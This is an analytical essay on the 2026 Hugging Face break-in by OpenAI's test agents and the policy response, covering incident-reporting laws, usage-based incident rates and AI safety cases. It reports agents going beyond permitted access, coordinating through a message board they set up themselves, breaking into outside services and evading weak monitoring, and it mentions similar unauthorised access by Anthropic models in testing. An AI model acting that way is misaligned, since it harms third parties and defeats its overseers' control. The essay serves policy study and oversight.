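Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and found no tampering with public models. The company later said that the accessed data included five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models broke into four accounts on four outside services in all, and that most of their 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed. The agents also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

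OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team fixed the weakness it had found, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. Within days, the agents had a new message board. OpenAI did not connect its models to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

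The break-in's signal value was therefore much greater than its harm. It revealed that OpenAI had not applied to these tests the monitoring it used elsewhere, which the company estimated would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The break-in also surprised people who study such systems professionally. One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they had assumed early reports of agents leaving each other notes might be garbled.

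METR's account has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The team relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, so its counts are approximate. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The events of May were outside its scope, so what is known about the earliest warnings comes mostly from OpenAI.

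### What came before and what came after

Several of the government actions that people now associate with the break-in came before it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Relation to the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reveals that its Mythos model can find long-hidden security flaws | Earlier |
| Early June | Executive order calls for voluntary government access to top models before release | Earlier |
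| 12 June | Commerce Department makes Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July | Earlier |
| 13 July | Date on the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act | Before the break-in was public |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | |
| 23 July | Two members of Congress announce the bill | Cites the break-in |
| 28 July | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Perhaps a partial response |
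| August | Fifteen states demand answers from OpenAI | Direct response |
| September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for a slowdown | Perhaps a partial response |
| 14 September | President Trump calls fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" | No visible effect |
| 4 October | Trump announces a task force on AI | Unclear |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Direct response |
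| November | Amodei outlines legislation | Builds on his proposals of June |
| 19 November | Trump tells foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation" | No visible effect |

The most forceful federal action of the year followed a company's announcement rather than an accident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) credits the Mythos disclosure with jolting the administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. The June order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's withdrawal. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

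The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but the break-in may not have prompted it. The letter opens with the prospect of AI automating AI research, and on 4 June Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause. The blogger Zvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes the full text.

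The break-in probably had more effect on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and the company paused some of its training. OpenAI then endorsed the letter, which it had helped to word. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported him.

Amodei set out the details in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He had already proposed much of this in June, when he argued for binding rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should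 block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for loss of control, among other dangers.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Compulsory testing could burden small developers more than Anthropic, but the waiting period would mainly restrict whoever has the strongest models, including Anthropic. From the other side, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that month accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it.

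Trump's position is harder to connect to the break-in. The White House first said that his technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was monitoring the situation, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. Eight weeks after the disclosure, Trump was still dismissing the danger. The task force, which he named the "Super Intelligence Force", followed in October, and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. If the break-in had changed his mind, the change should have come sooner and lasted longer. The September appeals from the industry's leaders are at least as likely to explain his softer tone in the autumn.

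### A bill for a different failure

By early December 2026 the break-in had apparently produced no new binding law. The measure most closely tied to it is the AI Kill Switch Act. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that a draft of the bill was written three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the break-in when they announced the bill. Kingdon's account of policy windows predicts this sequence.

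The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) fits this event poorly. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after a "covered incident". But it defines such incidents as happening "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested. A court might decide that the exemption ended when the agents reached other companies' systems, but the bill has no such provision. It also applies to technology that a company offers to others, and the model mainly responsible was for internal use only.

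More importantly, OpenAI could already switch its agents off, and it began to on 19 July, when it noticed what they were doing. The failure was that nobody noticed for more than a week, and a shutdown order would not have come any sooner. The bill's requirement to report incidents within 15 days comes closer to addressing this, though a company can report only what it has detected.

California relied on existing laws. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. In its complaint, the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It also alleged that OpenAI had admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI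 replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The fines could be trivial. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so if a court counted only 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, but it could address the faults that investigators found.

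### Whether opinion moved

Most Americans were worried about AI after the break-in. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Most people were also worried long before the break-in. In 2023 a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, found that 72 per cent wanted to slow AI development and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that year found that 61 per cent thought AI could threaten humanity's future. The questions were worded too differently to treat the changes from 72 to 64 per cent and from 61 to 73 per cent as trends. The break-in did not create these majorities, but finding out whether it enlarged them would require polls that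 asked the same question shortly before and after July.

Like the surveys about driverless cars, these answers don't show whether anyone would change their vote over the issue. A single vivid failure might raise the issue's priority without changing the share of people who are worried, and none of these questions would measure that.

### Who decides that it was a warning?

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Many people concerned about AI have hoped for one because they think people ignore an abstract danger until something makes it concrete. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* compares a warning shot to a bad blood test. Its author had long known that certain habits were unhealthy, but changed them only after seeing the results.

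Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks this hope is misplaced. In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), she imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals at first blame power cuts or faulty updates, and by the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest. She argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and see what to do next. Campaigners therefore have to do the same persuading whether or not a disaster comes.

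The essayist Gwern is more sceptical of the idea of a warning shot. Gwern's argument grew out of the 2023 reaction to Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened its users. It holds that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because by definition nothing terrible has happened yet. Some people see a warning in the same incident that others treat as a minor bug to patch. People who promise to take a danger seriously once they see a warning shot therefore haven't said what would convince them.

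The events at OpenAI support Gwern's argument about the early signs. In the first days of July, OpenAI's security team treated the agents' activity as a security weakness, fixed it and resumed the tests. The team did not clearly understand what the message board meant, although colleagues had seen something similar in May. OpenAI did draw the larger conclusion after the agents broke into Hugging Face, which is more than Gwern's argument would suggest. Hugging Face had published its own account first, and this helped.

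Elmore's prediction of confusion partly came true. The German broadcaster DW mentions unsubstantiated claims that the break-in was a publicity stunt. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly states that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. But although the cause was public within days, people still disagreed about the remedy. California blamed one company's negligence, while OpenAI described a challenge facing the whole industry.

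Such disagreement does not prove that anyone is ignoring the evidence. Suppose an event is five times as likely if a danger is real as if it is not. Someone who gave the danger a 10 per cent chance beforehand should now give it 36 per cent, and someone who gave it 50 per cent should now give it 83. They still disagree, although both have taken the same evidence into account. People can also avoid Gwern's circle by writing down, before an event, how likely they think it is under each view. Few did so for a break-in by hundreds of cooperating agents.

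### Chernobyl and the missing treaty

Some people hope that a warning shot would lead to an international agreement, and they usually cite Chernobyl as the precedent. The reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and the Soviet government admitted the accident. By 26 September the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had adopted two conventions. One obliges countries to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross borders, and the other provides for mutual assistance.

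This speed was possible because the fallout had harmed many countries, its source was beyond dispute, and the IAEA had both the technical staff and the trust of the two Cold War blocs. The agency had also issued voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which gave the negotiators a starting point.

Where these conditions were missing, international agreements were weaker or absent. Three Mile Island exposed faults that the United States could correct on its own, and no treaty followed. The Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but produced only a non-binding action plan. After Covid-19, governments disputed the origin of the virus and took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which the United States did not join and which has no direct means of enforcement.

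These cases are too few to establish a general rule. Countries reached the pandemic agreement while still arguing about the pandemic's cause, and they agreed the Antarctic and Outer Space treaties without a disaster to prompt them. Existing institutions seem to matter most for how quickly countries reach an agreement. OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, so attribution was clear, but the break-in did little harm across borders, and AI has no international body with the IAEA's standing. The earlier cases therefore gave no good reason to expect a treaty by December.

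### Outages without a culprit

The failures of November 2026 were the opposite case, since they affected many people but nobody could show that AI was to blame. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI, but the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up* that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

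A cluster like this can occur by chance. If outages this prominent happened independently and averaged one a week, the chance of five or more in a given week would be 0.4 per cent, and the chance of at least one such week in a year would be about 17 per cent. The average of one a week is an assumption, but the calculation illustrates why five failures in seven days are weak evidence of a common cause.

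AI may still have contributed indirectly to the outages, because organisations were rushing to repair software flaws that AI had found, and rushed repairs can break things. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. A regulator responding to the outages would therefore need to look at how organisations install urgent repairs, which has little to do with agents escaping from tests. The outages were far more noticeable to the public than the break-in, but gave much less evidence of what AI systems might do.

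### A base rate for something new

A single break-in is not enough to establish how often AI agents break into other companies. It occurred in the 68 days between 12 May, when an agent first left a message for others, and 19 July, when OpenAI started shutting the tests down. One break-in in that time is consistent with anything from one every seven years to about thirty a year. Including the previous decade would lower the estimate without making it more accurate, because earlier models could not have done this.

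The share of agents involved, seven hundred out of tens of thousands, or a few per cent, is also a poor estimate of how many agents will attack a stranger's computers. These agents influenced one another through a message board that a single agent had started, so they amount to one event.

Researchers can rerun this kind of failure, unlike a reactor accident. OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. Researchers can use such tests to estimate how often a failure occurs without waiting for more break-ins, but only for failures that someone has thought to test, and a model may behave differently outside the test.

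Even if each agent is very unlikely to fail, a failure somewhere can be likely when many agents are running. Suppose each agent independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something like the message board. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is 86 per cent. Making each agent a hundred times less likely to do it would cut that to 2 per cent, but running a hundred times as many agents would then bring it back to 86 per cent.

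## Incident reporting with and without rates

In California, researchers can check press coverage of AI failures against a fuller record. Companies testing self-driving cars there have had to report each collision to the DMV within ten days, and their total mileage once a year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, 2026) compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that volunteers and editors compile from news stories. They found little sign that the two records rose and fell together.

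### Press reports against mandatory reports

The database contained 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from July 2014 to February 2025. The comparison with DMV collision reports begins in January 2019. Abraham and colleagues count 85 months in it, but their dates span only 74. The database recorded at most four incidents in a month, while the DMV received up to 22 collision reports.

The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 is no linear relationship. One series therefore accounts for only about 1.5 per cent (0.123 squared) of the variation in the other. Because news stories can appear long after a crash, the researchers also shifted the series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation they found was 0.199, which could easily be due to chance.

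They then sorted each month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and trend of the counts. The phases from the two records matched in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, so 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it is (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

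That figure makes the database look slightly worse than it is. In 46 of the 85 months, the database had no incidents and so got the label "no evidenced occurrence". The DMV record never received that label, so those months could not match. The labels matched in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

The study's most useful comparison is between incident counts and rates. From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while the cars drove more. The rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. However, the data are also consistent with a steady rate, because a trend at least this steep would appear by chance about 27 per cent of the time if the true rate had not changed (p = 0.274).

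The study has other limits. Its 75 incidents seem to include Teslas with a human driver and crashes outside California, neither of which the DMV's reports cover, so the two records differ partly because they count different things. The phases depend on thresholds that the researchers chose, and they accept that others might choose different ones. Most importantly, a catalogue of news stories could miss hundreds of minor collisions and still record nearly every serious crash, and the study did not test whether this one does. Sean McGregor, who started the database, co-wrote the study, so its main criticism of the database does not come from a rival.

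According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), the database held 962 incidents by March 2025, each with between 1 and 58 news reports. A handful of people, mostly the database's editors, had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most contributors had submitted one. McGregor modelled the project on aviation, where investigators publish detailed findings, but news stories rarely explain what went wrong inside an AI system. Since 2023 the editors have collected responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have one.

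By October 2025 the total had reached 1,200, a quarter more than in March. That could reflect more failures, more use of AI, more press interest or busier editors. The press can also mistake its own coverage for independent evidence. According to a post on the database's blog, described by Abraham and colleagues, fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) was "now a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The blog post summarised incidents that the database had taken from the news, so this was a small availability cascade.

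### Why reports can triple

The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = incidents per unit of use × amount of use × share of incidents reported

Suppose reports about an AI agent rise from 20 to 60 a year while its use grows from 1 million runs to 10 million. A headline that incidents had tripled would be accurate, but the rate would have fallen by 70 per cent, from 20 per million runs to 6.

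Now suppose that use does not change and 100 incidents happen every year. If newspapers cover 20 of them one year and 60 the next because a famous accident has made editors interested, reports triple again, even though the agent has not changed. A new law requiring companies to report minor incidents could have the same effect.

Knowing how much AI systems are used solves only part of the problem, because the share of incidents reported can also change. If reported incidents tripled while use grew tenfold, the reported rate would fall by 70 per cent. But if the share of incidents reported also fell by half, the true rate would fall by only 40 per cent. A reliable trend needs both a count of use and a reporting rule that stays the same.

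The number of automated-vehicle crashes reported in the United States depends partly on the reporting rules and on how companies learn of crashes. In 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) added a damage threshold for minor crashes and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. Both changes reduce the number of reports without making any car safer. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call. Similarly, an AI company that reads its agents' logs closely will find more failures than one that does not. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they report could therefore penalize those that look hardest for failures.

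### What five sets of rules require

The table compares NHTSA's order with four sets of rules for AI. SB 53 is California's law on the most powerful AI models, and the RAISE Act is New York's. The other two are the reporting duty in Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act and the EU's separate code of practice for general-purpose models.

| | NHTSA's order | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 73 | EU code of practice |
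|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Crash with automation switched on | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; dangerous deception by a model | Same as SB 53 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | Same as Article 73, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 5 days if severe, otherwise monthly | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure |
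| Recipient | NHTSA | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | National regulators | European AI Office |
| Published? | Mostly | Yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly summary from 2028 | Not routinely | Not routinely |
| Near misses | No | Very few | Very few | No | Only those connected with a serious incident |
| Exposure | No | No | No | No | No |
| In force | 2021; current version June 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Originally August 2026 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |

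NHTSA's order has the lowest reporting threshold. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a report within five days if a crash kills anyone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. For driverless cars, it also requires one if any vehicle needs a tow. Less serious crashes involving driverless cars go into monthly reports, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The order includes crashes that a car may have helped to cause without touching anything. Waymo leaves these crashes out of its comparison with human drivers. The order runs for three years from April 2025.

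The two state laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under both, a "catastrophic risk" involves a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has reason to believe that an incident has occurred. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) notes that Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027.

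Article 73 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone the rules for these systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Article 73 would have little to apply to until those dates.

The code of practice covers the most powerful general-purpose models. It is voluntary, but the AI Act requires their developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and following the code is one way to show compliance. Unlike the other four regimes, the code also calls for any data on near misses that seem connected with the incident.

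### The break-in that fell below the threshold

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the break-in did not meet the law's threshold for a report. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), losing control of a model triggers a report only if it causes death or bodily injury. New York copied this wording, so its law will have the same gap.

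Both laws also cover a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. This provision would not cover an agent that attacks strangers without deceiving its developer. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Those summaries could mention near misses, though the developer decides how serious they were.

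The EU code comes closer to covering the break-in, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. It is less clear whether this applies to a model that a company uses only internally, as OpenAI used the model mainly responsible for the break-in.

One argument for a high threshold is that regulators can receive more reports than they can handle if it is too low. Wei and Heim (2026) give this warning in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which studied reporting in nine American industries. That risk seems small here. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, and a small office could read about that many reports.

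Near misses are worth the effort of reporting because they are much more common than harmful incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. If AI incidents had a similar mix, a law that covered only major harm would miss more than 99 per cent of them. Many of the missed incidents could still reveal a serious fault, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did two years before Three Mile Island.

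OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), a report on implementing the law, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. New York may be able to move faster. Its new office can add reporting requirements by rule, so it could probably ask for reports of near misses without returning to the legislature.

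The penalties are another weakness. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for its first failure to report an incident. Since the law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, the fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### Publicity and candour

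NHTSA publishes nearly everything that companies report under its order. A company can ask it to withhold only the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in the conditions its designers intended. The American laws on AI models make much less public. The California Legislature's summary of SB 53 states that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the same exemption in New York. The public will see only anonymised yearly summaries. Because so few companies are large enough to be covered, officials may have to make these summaries very vague to keep readers from guessing whose model failed.

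Confidentiality can make people more honest about their mistakes, and the best evidence comes from aviation. Since 1975, aviation workers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can punish these workers, so it had NASA run the system. NASA removes their names from the reports, and the FAA cannot use the reports against them, with some exceptions. Wei and Heim report that the system has received more than 2 million reports, some of them about hazards that no other source had revealed.

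The same design failed on the railways, where NASA also runs a confidential system for reporting near misses. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models. Aviation's voluntary programmes also depended on labour unions, which hardly exist in AI, and on a close relationship with the regulator that could become regulatory capture.

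Wei and Heim classify incident reporting systems by seven features: their goal, who reports and to whom, the type of incident, how close it came to harm, whether reporting is mandatory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report. The goal largely determines the rest. A system meant to help an industry learn works best when people can report candidly with little to fear, while one meant to hold companies to account needs mandatory reporting and penalties. Few systems achieve both goals, and Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems.

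Publicity has a drawback even when reporting is compulsory. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records. But the insurance institute IIHS could check Waymo's safety claims only because NHTSA publishes crash reports. If those reports had been secret, the public would have had to rely on Waymo's own analysis.

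AI probably needs two reporting systems. In the first, companies would have to report serious incidents, and the regulator would publish how many there were, with a short account of each. In the second, engineers could report near misses in confidence to a body that cannot punish them or their employer. These reports couldn't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody would know what share of near misses people had reported, but they could reveal faults before anyone was hurt.

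### Counting the use of AI

A published number of incidents must be divided by some measure of use to give a rate. Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53 and IRMI's text of the RAISE Act list the same four items for an incident report: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Neither list includes how much people used the model. California's new rules for driverless cars, by contrast, require companies to report their mileage.

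AI has no obvious equivalent of the mile, and the best measure depends on the harm. The number of users suits harms that build up over months, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, while the number of conversations suits dangerous replies. For agents, the choice is between counting runs, meaning separate tasks, and counting hours of autonomous work. It can reverse a comparison, as these two imaginary agents show:

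| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Average length | 6 minutes | 5 hours |
| Total hours | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Incidents | 10 | 10 |
| Incidents per million runs | 10 | 100 |
| Incidents per million hours | 100 | 20 |

Agent B looks ten times as dangerous per run but five times as safe per hour, so regulators should collect both measures. They should also separately count runs in which an agent can reach the internet or use someone's passwords, as researchers separate freeways from city streets. Even then, a rate can be misleading if agents influence one another, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

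When researchers lack real figures on use, they have to rely on weak substitutes. Abraham and colleagues estimated how widely people used deepfake software by counting the stars, a kind of bookmark, that programmers had given eight projects on the website GitHub. Stars measure programmers' interest rather than use, since a fraudster can make thousands of fake videos without starring a project.

Companies have understandable reasons to keep their usage figures private. Rivals could use the number of conversations or agent runs to estimate a company's revenue and computing costs. The hours agents spend on internal research would show how far the company has automated its own work. A published incident rate would give plaintiffs' lawyers and competitors' salespeople a number to quote. Some developers don't have complete figures because their models run inside other companies' products. If anyone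 can download a model and run it privately, nobody can count its use.

Most of these objections are to publishing exact exposure figures, which regulators do not need to do. Companies could give exact figures in confidence to the regulator, which could publish them rounded to the nearest power of two. Rounding would lose little precision while incidents are rare, because a count of three, like that of Waymo's serious crashes, already leaves a roughly fourteenfold range for the underlying average. Rounding would change the exposure figure by a factor of about 1.4 at most.

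## What a failure should do to a safety case

An incident rate is more useful when regulators can compare it with a prediction. A good safety case contains a prediction because its author has to say how safe the system is and why. Regulators can then judge a failure by which part of the argument it contradicts rather than by how much attention it gets.

### The parts of a safety case

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as that a system will not cause severe harm in a stated use. An argument divides that claim into smaller ones, and evidence such as test results supports the smallest. Whoever writes the case should also state their assumptions and answer the objections they know of, which engineers call defeaters.

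Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its main parts, with an objection that outside reviewers later raised, were:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend |
| Argument | To do so it would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an understanding of its own situation, and it lacks at least one of these |
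| Evidence | Results on test tasks that stand in for these abilities |
| Assumption | People under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do |
| Objection | People have caused severe harm under normal oversight without hiding anything |

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) supports their objection with two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes.

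CrowdStrike's accident exceeds the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, though Knight Capital's loss does not. Nobody intended either accident, but both count against the assumption because they show that ordinary checks can let through a single disastrous change. Google DeepMind could have learned this from other companies' failures without waiting for its own.

The reviewers also wanted the case to state what behaviour would make it invalid. This matters because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that the case says the model lacks. For example, a model that understands its situation better is also a more useful product.

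### Safety cases and risk reports for AI

The UK government's AI Security Institute began researching safety cases in 2024. Its researchers have since produced a template for arguing that a model is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks, and a sketch of a case that relies on controls around the model. Feakins and colleagues criticise this work for concentrating on the decision to release a model. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a justification of a decision already made, as the Nimrod's did.

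The comparison with engines has limits. Developers train an AI model rather than designing its behaviour part by part, so they have to rely more on tests. But they choose the training data, the monitoring and agents' internet access, and a safety case can cover all of these from the start.

Anthropic publishes risk reports that work much like safety cases. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight numbered claims about this risk, including that the company has considered enough of the ways harm could happen. The report also has a section on the argument's limitations.

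In that report, Anthropic raised its rating of the danger from "very low" to "low" after a series of incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and a fourth during testing by the UK institute. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK institute's test when it published the report.

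The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, but raised it to reflect uncertainty. This differs little from raising it because the arguments had weakened, since an incident that makes people less sure of an argument is evidence against it. Still, Anthropic was right to raise the rating, and it did so before it had a full explanation.

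The new rating had little visible effect on the company's plans. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic did not intend to release its strongest internal model, but it was not slowing development in general. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models, dated 1 September, repeats the rating of "low". Outsiders can't easily check such a rating against events unless the company also says how many incidents it expects.

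### The SELF DRIVE bill

Anthropic and Google DeepMind published their arguments voluntarily, but California already requires safety cases for driverless cars, and a bill in Congress, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, would require them nationwide. The bill would ban the sale of any automated driving system without a safety case to support the conclusion that it poses no unreasonable risk. The case would have to cover the hardware and software, the conditions in which the car can drive, and how it responds to pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses. NHTSA would have until 30 September 2027 to turn this requirement into a detailed safety standard.

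Manufacturers would certify their own safety cases and show them to NHTSA only on request. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of an earlier draft, explains that American carmakers already certify compliance with federal standards this way. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called the arrangement "problematic" because companies would not have to submit their cases routinely.

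Official approval would not guarantee a good safety case. Britain's offshore regulator had accepted cases from many operators who neglected their safety equipment. But Brooks's objection holds even if NHTSA approves nothing. If the agency doesn't ask for a case until after a crash, it may struggle to tell what the manufacturer believed beforehand. Routine filing would give it a copy dated before the crash, which nobody could rewrite to fit what happened.

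Vague wording is another problem. Sidley points out that federal vehicle standards must be objective, yet the bill's criteria include whether a car responds "appropriately" and gives "sufficient" warning. A manufacturer and NHTSA could disagree about whether a safety case meets these criteria. NHTSA is separately planning tests of how driverless cars behave, after Waymo's cars drove through construction zones and failed to stop for school buses. Those tests could supply some of the precision the bill lacks. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency aims to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends.

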